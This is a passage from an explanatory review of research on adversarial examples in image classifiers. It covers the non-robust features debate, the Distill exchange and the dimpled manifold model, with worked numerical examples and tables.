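The other reason is that fixed labels let the network fit the training set well with a rule that fails on normal images. It could ignore the perturbations, recognize the object in each picture, and predict the next class on the list. To see how far the network had learned this rule, Ilyas and colleagues also scored it against test labels shifted by one class. Its predictions matched the shifted labels on 16.2% of images and the true labels on 43.7%, so it had evidently relied more on the invisible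 patterns than on the visible objects.

They then made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead. A perturbation of length 0.5 usually cannot change such a network's prediction, so it should add few non-robust features of the target class. With fixed labels, accuracy fell to 5.8% because the new network had learned to predict the shifted labels, which it did on 65.5% of images. With random labels, accuracy was still 25.2%, well above guessing, as the loophole would predict. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that the loophole contributed a little to the random-label result in the main experiment and found no evidence that it affected the fixed-label result.

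The two-number example shows why these results favour World A. With random labels, x₁ is almost uncorrelated with the assigned label, so suppose the new model uses only x₂. In World A, it classifies 97.7% of normal points correctly, because x₂ predicts the label. In World B, x₂ is 0 for every normal point, so the model's accuracy is 50%, which is chance. With fixed labels, the scores were 91% in World A and 16% in World B. CIFAR-10 matches World A, with accuracy well above chance for both kinds of labels but lower for fixed labels. The control with the robust network looks like World B, with accuracy below chance when the labels are fixed.

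Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the networks did well because researchers had tuned their methods to the CIFAR-10 test set over many years. They evaluated the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images collected separately. The network trained on random labels scored 55%, and the one trained on fixed labels scored 44%.

Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Goh and Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, soon reproduced the main result, each writing their own code for the relabelling experiment. Nakkiran found that it worked with L2 and L∞ attacks and under many settings. In 2026, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones.

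These accuracies do not measure how much of each perturbation was meaningful. Suppose a perturbation combines a predictive pattern with a quirk of the network under attack. A new network can learn both from the relabelled images. The quirk does no harm on normal photographs, which hardly vary in that direction, and the predictive pattern lets the network classify them correctly. So the experiment shows that ordinary attacks alter useful features, but not whether they must do so to succeed.

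Engstrom and colleagues argue that the useful part of the perturbations cannot be tiny. If the perturbations contained only a trace of the target class, a network trained on fixed labels would still have relied mainly on the visible objects, but it did not. This is a good argument that the patterns are easy for a new network to learn, but it does not show how much they contributed to fooling the old one.

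### Transfer between architectures

In the features account, adversarial examples transfer because separately trained networks learn the same fragile patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues derived a more specific prediction from this. Some architectures may be better than others at picking up the patterns that a ResNet-50, a common image network, relies on. Those architectures should learn more from images relabeled using a ResNet-50. When trained normally, they should also be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for a ResNet-50.

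They tested VGG-16, Inception-v3, ResNet-18, DenseNet and ResNet-50 itself. They trained each architecture on the fixed-label images and recorded its accuracy on the normal test set, which ranged from roughly 25% to 50%. They then trained each architecture on the original data and measured how often attacks on the first ResNet-50 fooled it, which ranged from roughly 60% to 100%. The attacks more often fooled the architectures that had learned more from the fixed-label images. The same pattern appeared when an attack counted as successful only if the second network chose the attacker's target class.

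Five architectures and one source network are not much evidence for a trend, and two of the five belong to the same family as the source. Similar networks might share accidents as well as features, which could raise the transfer rate. But shared accidents would not help a network classify normal photographs, so they cannot explain the accuracy that was compared with the transfer rate. Engstrom and colleagues later added a point for adversarial examples that Nakkiran had built not to transfer. New networks could not learn the real classes from these examples either, and the point fell on the same trend line.

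### Two ways of measuring distance

The paper also solves a simple case mathematically. The data form two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ, with the same covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction. The learner estimates μ and Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the data most probable. It then labels a point x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. In World A, for example, μ is (1, 0.1), the variances are 1 and 0.0025, and Σ⁻¹μ gives the familiar weights (1, 40).

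The attacker's budget limits the L2 length of a change v to a point, while the classifier in effect uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which measures the change in standard deviations of the data. In World A, a step of 0.2 has the same L2 length in either direction, but it is 0.2 standard deviations along x₁ and 4 standard deviations along x₂. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a non-robust feature is a direction in which a change is small in L2 length but large in Mahalanobis distance.

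They prove that the mismatch determines how vulnerable the learner is. Instead of a fixed budget, the attacker in the theorem pays a penalty for larger perturbations, at a rate C. If the data have variances σ₁ to σ_d along their d main axes, the attack raises the loss, up to a constant factor, by

[ sum over i of ( Cσᵢ / (Cσᵢ − 1) )² ] − d

where C must be large enough to make every Cσᵢ greater than 1. For a given total variance, this is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the two ways of measuring distance then agree up to a scale factor. Take two dimensions and C = 2. Variances of 1 and 1 give an increase of 6, while variances of 1.4 and 0.6, which have the same total, give about 36. Nearly all of the second figure comes from the direction with less variance.

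A second theorem describes what adversarial training does. The learner still finds the true μ, but its estimate of the covariance changes to

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

Here I is the identity matrix, which has the same variance in every direction, and λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. When 1/λ is zero, the formula gives the true Σ. As 1/λ increases, the learner treats the data as more spread out than they are, with the greatest relative change in the directions where the data vary least.

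In World A, setting 1/λ to 0.005 corresponds to perturbations with a typical length of about 0.05. This raises the estimated variance of x₂ from 0.0025 to 0.01, which cuts its weight from 40 to 10, while the weight of x₁ stays at about 1. The learner now relies less on x₂, which is reliable evidence on normal points but which an attacker could tamper with. As a result, accuracy on normal points falls from 98.7% to 96.4%, and accuracy under the earlier attack of length 0.2 rises from 9% to about 49%.

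The weights also turn slightly towards the line joining the two class centres. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for the least favourable μ. They offer it as a reason the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to look more meaningful to people than those of ordinary networks.

However, robustness does not always reduce accuracy. The paper gives another two-dimensional example in which some classifiers are perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with any standard loss produces one that is accurate but fragile. In that example, adversarial training finds a robust classifier without losing accuracy.

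The theory only loosely matches real attacks. Its attacker tries to make each point improbable under the learner's model of the point's true class, and does this best by pushing the point away from the centre of that class. For about half of the points, this also pushes them away from the other class, which an attacker trying to cause a misclassification would not do.

Results about Gaussian data can also fail to carry over to images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on Gaussian data even when an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed its training points, leaving almost all of them effectively mislabelled. The same does not hold for CIFAR-10. The theory defines non-robust features precisely, but the evidence that photographs contain them comes from the experiments.

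### Limits of the claim

Ilyas and colleagues used their results to argue against several earlier explanations. Tanay and Griffin had blamed overfitting, but patterns learned by overfitting would not help a new network classify unseen photographs. Theories based on high dimension imply that errors must lie close to almost every input, yet adversarial training produces networks that resist many small attacks. And if networks were fragile because they are too linear, less linear networks should be more robust, but they are not.

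Ilyas and colleagues claim that useful, non-robust features exist and that standard attacks exploit them. Their evidence does not show that every adversarial example alters a useful feature, and they cite adversarial examples by Nakkiran that do not. But the claim is enough to support their practical conclusion that a classifier could remain vulnerable even if a developer removed all its accidental errors, unless training also discouraged it from using fragile patterns.

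Engstrom and colleagues note that architecture matters as well as data, because a dataset may contain a predictive but fragile pattern that only some architectures can learn. Two networks trained on the same images could therefore have different weaknesses.

The paper calls adversarial examples a "human phenomenon" because people decide which changes are too small to matter. The classifier is trained only to be accurate on the data, and a non-robust feature can be as useful for that as any other. The paper therefore argues that an explanation of a classifier's decision cannot be both faithful and easy to understand while the classifier relies on patterns that people cannot see. Methods that tidy up such explanations afterwards would hide part of what the classifier uses. To make a classifier both robust and understandable, developers would have to build human preferences about features into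 its training.

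## August 2019: adversarial examples that carry no features

Three months after Ilyas and colleagues released their paper, the online journal Distill published six comments on it, with replies from the MIT team. In their introduction to the exchange, Engstrom and colleagues report that some commenters spent weeks replicating the results and running new experiments, and that no replication failed. The disagreement was about what the results meant. Nakkiran's comment did the most to narrow the claim. He made adversarial examples that fool one network, leave other networks almost unaffected, and contain nothing that helps a new network recognize the real classes.

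### An attack that fools only one network

Nakkiran expected the direction that PGD follows to include some real evidence for the target class. Turning a dog into an aeroplane might make the picture slightly bluer, for example, because aeroplanes usually appear against a blue background. To keep such evidence out, he trained ten more ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, which differed from the network under attack only in their random starting weights. His attack takes PGD steps that lower

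L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. The first term falls as f moves towards the target class. The second rises if the other ten start to doubt the true class. Making the background bluer would lower the first term but raise the second, so the search has to rely on changes that affect f alone.

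Nakkiran then trained a twelfth network, which had played no part in the attack, and counted how often it chose the attacker's target class.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Modified attack, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| PGD, L2 limit of 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Modified attack, L2 limit of 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

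Transfer almost disappeared, while the attack remained about as effective against its own target.

Combining the two worlds of the two-number example gives a similar pattern. Let x₁ and x₂ behave as in World A, and add an input x₃ that is always 0 in the data. The attacked model computes x₁ + 40x₂ + 40x₃, where the last weight is an accident of training, and a second model computes x₁ + 40x₂. An ordinary attack of length 0.2 splits its change almost equally between x₂ and x₃. It raises the error rate of the attacked model to 99.8% and that of the second model to 62%. The modified attack gains nothing by changing x₂, so it changes only x₃, by the full 0.2. This raises the attacked model's error rate to 91% and leaves the second model's at its usual 1.3%.

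Nakkiran also repeated the relabelling experiment with fixed wrong labels, in which every dog is labelled "frog". The last column shows how well the new network's predictions match test labels shifted in the same way.

| Attack used to make the training images | Accuracy on true labels | Accuracy on shifted labels |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified attack, L∞ | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
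| Modified attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the modified attack, accuracy fell well below the 10% expected from guessing, because the new network had learned to recognize the visible object and name the next class on the list. The three-input example would behave similarly. In the attacked points, x₁ and x₂ still match the old label. Only x₃ matches the new label, and x₃ is 0 on every normal point.

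The second term of the loss could have exaggerated this failure. It penalizes evidence for the target class but also rewards evidence for the true class, and any extra evidence for the true class would also push the new network towards the shifted labels. The effect is probably small, because the ten networks had trained on the same images and would already have been confident about most of them.

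Crawford and colleagues reproduced the result in 2026. They also applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples with an L∞ limit of 16/255, as they had done to the network's training images. The network still assigned the target class to about 95% of ordinary PGD examples, but to only 3.9% of the non-transferable ones, and 85.7% of the non-transferable ones returned to the correct class. Training with such changes favours patterns that survive them, so the non-transferable examples evidently depended on something other than those patterns.

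In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the construction and repeated that fixing a model's bugs will not be enough as long as some adversarial examples come from useful features. Removing only the non-robust features could also leave a network easy to fool, because for nearly every image, Nakkiran's attack found an error within 8/255 of the image that other networks did not share.

The MIT team argued that the useful part of an ordinary attack cannot be tiny, because new networks followed the perturbations more than the visible objects. Nakkiran's replications give this argument less support. With L2 attacks, the network followed the perturbations only slightly more often than the visible objects, and with L∞ attacks it followed the visible objects more often. Both of his PGD results are still well above the 2.5% from the modified attack, so the perturbations did carry information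 about the classes. How much a new network relies on that information rather than the visible object seems to depend on the attack and the training settings.

Nakkiran also drew a practical warning from the original experiment. If someone perturbs every training image slightly towards the next class on the list but keeps its correct label, a new network trained on those images should learn to associate each label with the next class's patterns. From the published figures, he calculated that the network would give 43.7% of normal photographs the label one place earlier on the list, labelling cats as birds and dogs as deer.

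### Black and white squares

The modified attack shows that a network trained on photographs has errors unrelated to useful features. But photographs also contain fragile patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on data without such patterns could become vulnerable. Nakkiran answered this question with a dataset of squares the size of CIFAR-10 images.

Every pixel of a white square has the value +1 and every pixel of a black square −1, plus random noise of up to 0.1. One label in ten is wrong. The colours are easy to tell apart even under attack, because a white pixel is never below 0.9, so a classifier that uses the average brightness resists any L∞ perturbation smaller than 0.9.

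Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 squares until it matched 99.9% of the training labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 could then change its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. He concluded that the network first learns the correct boundary and later changes it to fit the wrong labels. The pixel noise also matters because only it distinguishes a mislabelled white square from the others.

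A rough calculation shows why such a small perturbation can be enough. About 500 of the white squares are labeled "black". Suppose the network adds up how closely an image's noise matches the noise in each of those 500, and outputs "black" when the total exceeds the average total for the 500 squares. A new white square's total is typically about 40% of that threshold in size, and is as often negative as positive, so the network classifies more than 99% of new squares correctly. But an attacker can add about three times the threshold to the total by shifting each of the 3,072 pixels by 0.01 in whichever direction raises it.

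This failure does not fit the off-manifold account well either. The noise already varies by 0.1, so a shift of 0.01 leaves about 95% of the pixels inside their normal range, and an attacker could leave the rest unchanged with little loss of effect. The resulting image could have come from the data. It is just as probable as any other individual white square, but such images are so rare as a group that random sampling would practically never find one. Similarly, in the concentric spheres experiment of Gilmer and colleagues, a search found errors on valid inputs that millions of random tests had missed. An error can therefore be a "bug" in Nakkiran's sense without being off the manifold.

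*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) later confirmed more generally that fitting wrong labels can severely damage robustness while leaving test accuracy intact. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proved a similar result for cases where the true rule is itself robust, as it is with the squares.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version that applies to any classifier that fits all its training labels, however it was trained. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, and it takes N balls, each with a radius of half the attacker's budget, to cover all possible inputs. With at least

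(8N / η) · log(2N / δ)

training examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that an attacker can cause an error on a quarter or more of the data. The reason is that, with enough examples, most inputs have a mislabelled training point within reach, and the classifier has learned to get that point wrong.

Covering the white squares for a budget of 0.01 takes 20 intervals per pixel, so N, the number of examples required, is about 20 to the power 3,072, which has almost 4,000 digits. But Nakkiran's network broke after 10,000 examples. Paleka and Sanyal also proved that, for some data, a classifier can fit an exponentially large number of noisy labels and remain robust. Another classifier could therefore fit the squares' labels safely, so the vulnerability comes from the way an ordinary network fits the noise. Paleka and Sanyal also found that human labelling mistakes do less harm than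 random errors at the same rate, so the squares probably overstate how much label noise contributes to the weakness of networks trained on photographs.

Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the squares example neatly demonstrates how overfitting can make a network vulnerable. They also thought it supported their view that the data matter, because the same kind of network does not become vulnerable when trained on squares without label noise.

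### The objection to the definition

Nakkiran avoided the formal definition of a non-robust feature when he described the squares, because he considered it "vacuous". He argued that every dataset has non-robust features under that definition, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that takes the same value on all real data.

A useful, non-robust feature can be constructed for the squares even though they contain no fragile pattern. Let f be the average brightness of an image. Let g equal f if every pixel is within the range that the data can produce, and −f otherwise. On real squares f and g are identical, so g is just as useful for predicting the label. But at least one of the 3,072 pixels is almost always very close to the edge of its range, and nudging it over the edge reverses the sign of g, so g meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

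The function g also describes an off-manifold error well, since it is correct on the data and wrong just outside it. Some off-manifold errors therefore meet the definition of a non-robust feature, so the definition cannot be used to decide between the two accounts.

Goh's mixtures of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one show the same gap. Engstrom and colleagues explained why the relabelling experiment rules them out. An attack on a mixture flips only its useless part. The robust part keeps its value but now appears with the wrong label, so a network trained on the results would fail on normal images, and the function g would fail in the same way.

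This reply in effect replaces the definition with a test. A perturbation contains useful, non-robust features if a new network can learn from it and then classify normal images. The test's results are sensible but depend on which networks one trains, whereas Nakkiran wanted a definition that depends only on the data. Goh described finding a definition that separates genuine non-robust features from mixtures as an open problem.

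His other construction, which adds up many fragile patterns, comes closer to fitting the features account. Suppose 200 uncorrelated patterns each have a correlation of 0.05 with the label, so each is nearly useless alone. Their sum has a correlation of 0.05 × √200, or about 0.71. If all the patterns are equally fragile, the sum, scaled to the same variance, is exactly as fragile as each of them. Adding weak patterns therefore produces a feature that is more useful but no more robust. Unlike a mixture, this feature is predictive in the same directions that the attacker changes.

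### How much robust features leak

In his other comment, Goh measured the loophole in the random-label version of the relabelling experiment, where an attack can make a robust feature weakly predictive of the new label. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and took its ten outputs, one per class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could check mathematically that they withstand L2 perturbations of 0.25. He then trained a second linear classifier on only these ten features of the relabelled images.

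Goh found that this classifier, with random labels, was right on 23.5% of normal test images. He compared this with an accuracy of 88% for the full experiment, but that appears to be the wrong figure. Ilyas and colleagues give 63.3% for CIFAR-10 and 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet. Subtracting the 10% expected from guessing leaves 13.5 of 53.3 percentage points, so robust features account for at least about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The true share could be higher, because a deep robust network might extract more information than ten linear features provide.

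With fixed labels, the same procedure gave 6.8% accuracy, worse than guessing, so the loophole does not explain that version of the result. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-label version partly to address this concern.

### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations were needed. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for only two passes, reaching 63.1% test accuracy. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images, with the first network's incorrect labels, classified 49.7% of the test images correctly.

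In another experiment, Wallace trained a network to classify handwritten digits and recorded the labels it gave to images from Fashion-MNIST, which contains only pictures of clothing. It labeled one dress an "8", for instance. A new network trained only on the clothing images and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

He interpreted all this as distillation, the technique of training one model to imitate another. A model's wrong answers contain a good deal of information about how it works. If it labels a horse on grass as a frog, a new network trained on that label can learn that green backgrounds suggest frogs, which is often true. On this reading, the new network in the relabelling experiment imitates the old one by learning from its errors.

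Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed. Their experiments had worked across different architectures, so the new network could not have been copying the old one's weights. It must have been copying features, which help on normal photographs only if they predict the label. They also argued against the idea that any dataset labelled consistently with a model's answers is enough to recover the model. The labels on Nakkiran's non-transferable examples match the attacked network's answers, yet a network trained on those examples learned nothing about the true classes.

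The experiments also differ in how labels are chosen. In Wallace's, the choice of label carries the information, because the first network's output determines which wrong label each image gets. In the relabelling experiment, a random draw or a fixed list determines the label, regardless of how the first network classifies the unaltered image. Anything the new network learns about the true classes must therefore come from the changed pixels. Wallace showed that networks can learn from wrong labels without perturbations, but his result does not identify another source for what the networks learned when the labels were fixed.

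The clothing experiment is harder to reconcile with the off-manifold account, in which a model's output on unfamiliar inputs is arbitrary. A digit classifier's answers about clothes look like nonsense, but they contained most of the information another network needed to recognize digits. Clothes and digits share edges, curves and a black background, so the clothing images are a fairly mild departure from the training data. The reply cites earlier researchers who could not reconstruct a ResNet-18 from its answers on random noise.

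### Brittleness without an attacker

Gilmer and Hendrycks objected to the narrow focus on tiny perturbations. They regarded non-robust features as one case of a familiar problem, in which models rely on superficial patterns that hold in the training data but fail when conditions change. They cited a network given photographs filtered to leave only the finest detail. The images looked plain grey to people, but the network still assigned half of them to the correct one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

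They also doubted that adversarial training makes models broadly robust. It helps against fine-grained noise but can make models more vulnerable to other changes. In one comparison, it cut accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. They thought the training had replaced one set of superficial patterns with another. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that researchers should study more kinds of change, and saw the filtered images as further evidence that models use whatever predicts the label.

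Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, later looked for errors caused by fragile patterns in ordinary photographs. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a mildly adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. On 10.0% of the images only the standard network was right, and on 4.3% only the adversarially trained one was. When they removed fine detail from the images in that 4.3%, the standard network classified almost a third of them correctly, which suggests that the detail had caused those errors.

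Some of these may be borderline images that any two networks could disagree on and any small change could cause to be classified differently. When Zhang and colleagues cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the images left the group, but roughly as many new ones joined it. When they transplanted the fine detail onto other photographs, the network gave those photographs the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time. Whatever misled the network was specific to each image, unlike a pattern that indicates the same class wherever it appears.

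The sixth comment concerned style transfer. A style transfer program repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture by adjusting it until a classifier's internal features match. This had worked well with the VGG family of networks and poorly with ResNets. Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, replaced an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and the same procedure produced much better pictures. Presumably the procedure could no longer match features through changes people cannot see. Nakano could not explain why VGG works without adversarial training, since it is only slightly more robust than a ResNet overall. The MIT team then measured individual layers and found that the first few VGG layers, which style transfer relies on, were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet.

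### What the exchange settled

By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. Both can be made from the same photograph within the same small perturbation budget, and ordinary PGD, whose objective favors neither, uses a mixture. Crawford and colleagues suggest that the two kinds lie on a continuum, because even an attack designed to avoid useful features may include some.

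The best-supported result is the link between how well adversarial examples transfer to other networks and how well new networks learn from them. The original evidence was a trend across five architectures, which could have had several explanations. Nakkiran's evidence is stronger because he manipulated transfer directly. He designed his attack only to stop the examples from fooling other networks, and new networks trained on them also failed to learn the true classes, as the features account predicts.

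The exchange did not establish how much of an ordinary attack's success comes from each kind of error. Transfer rates are a poor measure of this. In the three-input example, the second model gets 62% of the attacked points wrong, but that does not mean useful features caused 62% of the first model's errors. Either component of the attack alone could have made the first model misclassify most points.

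The two kinds of error respond to different repairs. Averaging several networks, as ensembles of reward models do, should remove only the kind that Nakkiran's attack exploits. Crawford and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimization protected networks specifically against the errors that other networks did not share. This training method seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

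## 2020 to 2024: testing both accounts again

The Distill exchange showed that both kinds of adversarial example exist, but not why training leaves networks vulnerable to either. Between 2020 and 2024, researchers revisited both accounts. Some proposed a mechanism that would place the decision boundary very close to the data. Others tested whether non-robust features are useful to networks trained in different ways, and worked out mathematically how a network can learn from perturbations. This work did not settle the dispute, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) still called the cause of adversarial examples an open problem.

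### A boundary that clings to the data

The geometric accounts of 2013 to 2018 explained why there is so much room for errors beside the data, but not why training would put the boundary near the data. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel argued that this happens in two phases. In the first few passes of training, the boundary moves close to the whole data manifold. It then forms shallow dimples, bending to one side around images of one class and to the other side around images of the other.

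Their illustration has clusters of red and blue points arranged like a chessboard on a flat sheet halfway up a cube. The network they trained separated the colours with a nearly horizontal surface that stayed close to the sheet, passing just below the red clusters and just above the blue ones, rather than with vertical walls cutting through the sheet, as one might expect. Every cluster was on the correct side, but a tiny vertical move would take a point across the surface.

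World B in the two-number example has a boundary of this kind. The classifier computes x₁ + 40x₂, and x₂ is always 0 in the data, so the boundary is the line x₂ = −x₁/40. A data point with x₁ = 1 is 1 away from the boundary along the x₁ axis, where the data lie, but only 0.025 away in the x₂ direction.

Shamir and colleagues attribute the clinging phase to the correction of misclassified points. If the boundary passes well above part of the sheet, all the points there fall on the same side, so one colour is misclassified, and correcting those errors pulls the boundary down. Where the boundary passes below the sheet, corrections pull it up. The dimples can then stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply in the vertical direction, and a gently bent surface is easier to learn than one with sharp walls.

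The model accounts for several facts. Adversarial examples are close because the dimples are shallow. Robustness reduces accuracy because deeper dimples need sharper bends, which can miss small clusters of images. The perturbations look like noise because they point away from all real images, including those of the target class. This last explanation is the weakest. An appendix to the same paper shows that perturbations with an L2 limit follow the outline of the object, while those with an L∞ limit look random largely because the attack changes every pixel by the same amount.

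In this picture, adversarial training only deepens the dimples. But a network trained in the ordinary way on the filtered images that Ilyas and colleagues made, with no attacked images, was still much harder to fool than a normal one. This is a problem for that claim, because if ordinary training always produced shallow dimples, it should have done so there too.

The two phases are also hard to see in a real network. Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and tracked the average distance from the test images to the decision boundary. The distance dropped during the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as their model predicts. But it was already small before training began, because a random boundary in so many dimensions passes close to almost every point.

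### Attacks on and off an estimated manifold

To test the model on photographs, Shamir and colleagues needed the directions that lie along the data manifold. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuild it. They then changed each number slightly and decoded the result to get a set of directions that span a flat approximation of the manifold near each image. The list had 16 numbers for MNIST, 128 for CIFAR-10 and 3,584 for ImageNet. They used only planes and cars from CIFAR-10, and only goldfish and white sharks from ImageNet.

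They then split ordinary PGD perturbations into a part along this estimated manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the manifold produced only 2% to 8% of the change in the classifier's score. An attack confined to the manifold had to move the image about four to six times as far as an unconfined attack, while one confined to the perpendicular directions had to move it only 1% to 3% further.

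These figures support the off-manifold account less strongly than they appear to when compared with what randomly chosen directions would give. If the score is roughly linear near an image, k of the n directions chosen at random should supply k/n of an ordinary attack's effect, and an attack confined to them should have to go √(n/k) times as far.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
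| Directions along the estimated manifold | 16 of 784 | 128 of 3,072 | 3,584 of 150,528 |
| Their share of the attack's effect | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Share expected from random directions | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed when confined to them | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
| Distance expected for random directions | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the manifold directions behaved much like random ones, but on MNIST they mattered more. Most of each attack was off the manifold because most directions are, and there is little sign that the networks had become especially sensitive to off-manifold directions. The paper also compares angles, and only the CIFAR-10 attacks were closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors were.

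The estimate of the manifold was also coarse. The average L2 distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its rebuilt copy was 7.88, while the attacks moved an image by only about 0.3. Shamir and colleagues say that compressing images mainly discards fine detail. Real photographs contain this detail, and under the features account, many non-robust features should be found in it. A perturbation that gave a car the fine texture of real planes would therefore mostly count as off the manifold by this measure.

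The pictures are more persuasive than the distances. The part of a perturbation that lay along the estimated manifold often made visual sense. It opened the loops of an 8 to make a 2, or turned the grass under a plane blue so that the plane looked like a ship at sea. The method partly explains this, because anything assembled from a decoder's outputs will look like part of an image. But the changes also suited the target class, which the method does not guarantee.

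Shamir and colleagues describe their view as complementary to the features account. They suggest that the off-manifold directions correspond to non-robust features and the directions along the manifold to robust ones. If so, their model describes where non-robust features are but leaves open whether those features predict anything.

### The relabelling experiment, redrawn

A purely geometric account has to explain why a network trained on adversarial examples with wrong-looking labels can classify normal images. Shamir and colleagues offer an explanation using two classes, cats and guacamole. Height here means distance off the manifold, so real images are at height 0.

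1. The first network's boundary passes 1 unit below the cats and 1 unit above the guacamoles. Anything above the boundary counts as a cat.
2. The attack moves each cat down 2 units and each guacamole up 2 units, so that both end up 1 unit past the boundary.
3. The new training set labels the lowered cats "guacamole" and the raised guacamoles "cat".
4. The second network's boundary first clings to this warped sheet of images. It then forms dimples 1 unit deep, passing above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles.
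5. Under the cats, the new boundary is therefore at height −1, and over the guacamoles it is at +1. This is where the first network's boundary was, so the second network classifies real cats and guacamoles correctly.

The arithmetic is right, but many other boundaries fit the same training set. Suppose each image has a position p, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for a guacamole, and a height h. Every image in the new training set is then at either (p, h) = (1, −2), labelled "guacamole", or (−1, 2), labelled "cat". All three rules below classify both points correctly.

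| Rule: "cat" if positive | Distance from training points to the boundary | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|---|
| p + h (the first network's rule) | 0.71 | 100% |
| h | 2.00 | undecided, since h = 0 |
| 2h − p | 2.24 | 0% |

A linear classifier trained for long enough would approach the third rule, because that rule leaves the widest margin. It has learned that cat shapes are labeled "guacamole". Real images have no change in height for it to use, so it misclassifies all of them. The geometric explanation works only if the second network stays close to the warped sheet in step 4. Shamir and colleagues illustrate that step with a schematic drawing.

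Nakkiran's non-transferable examples test the geometric account. His attack also pushed images a short way across the first network's boundary, which should be enough, on that account, for new networks trained on those images to learn the real classes. The new networks could not recognize the real classes, so the direction of the push matters too, as we would expect if only some directions contain patterns that predict the class.

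Shamir and colleagues list transfer between networks as their main unsolved problem and hope that the shared shape of the data manifold will help to explain it. If every network's decision boundary stays close to the same manifold, every network has errors near it. But a given perturbation fools two networks only if their dimples bend the same way along the same direction, and a shared manifold does not ensure this because there are thousands of possible directions.

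### Weights that training never changes

Melamed and colleagues, who include one of the inventors of the dimpled manifold model, put part of it on a firmer footing in 2023. They studied two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace passing through zero, so that training never changes the weights perpendicular to it. Their first theorem gives a minimum for how steeply the output changes in those directions. If the input has d dimensions, ℓ of them perpendicular to the data, and k of the network's m hidden neurons are active, then the length of the perpendicular gradient is, with high probability, at least

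√( kℓ / (2md) )

This is about 0.5 when half of the neurons are active and nearly all directions are empty. Adding training data does not lower it, because the theorem holds for any number and arrangement of points within the subspace.

A steep gradient alone does not guarantee that a perturbation will change the network's answer, so a second theorem constructs a perturbation that does. Its direction is the same for every input, and only its length varies. But the proof requires far more empty directions than neurons. With 3,072 input dimensions and 3,052 empty directions, it covers networks with at most eight hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues regard this requirement as a limitation of their proof technique.

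Here, the steep perpendicular gradients are left over from the random starting weights, whereas in the dimpled manifold model networks develop them because they make training easier. This suggests reducing the steepness by starting with smaller weights or by adding a penalty that shrinks all weights during training. Melamed and colleagues tried smaller starting weights in the first layer of three-layer networks, using MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions. An attacker then had to move further in the perpendicular directions to change the network's answer, but attacks within the data subspace were almost unaffected.

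Real photographs lie only approximately in a flat subspace. By the same paper's measurements, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10, and the other 2,856 share the remaining 5%. Training still adjusts weights on inputs that vary a little, and some of those inputs may be informative, like x₂ in World A.

Leftover random weights also cannot explain transfer, because they differ from one network to the next. The theorem explains errors like those that Nakkiran's attack exploits, but the errors that networks share need another explanation.

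### Other ways of training on the same images

If non-robust features are real properties of the data, many kinds of learner should be able to use them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested this with supervised learning and three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture and different representations to different pictures. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches. Diffusion models learn to remove added noise.

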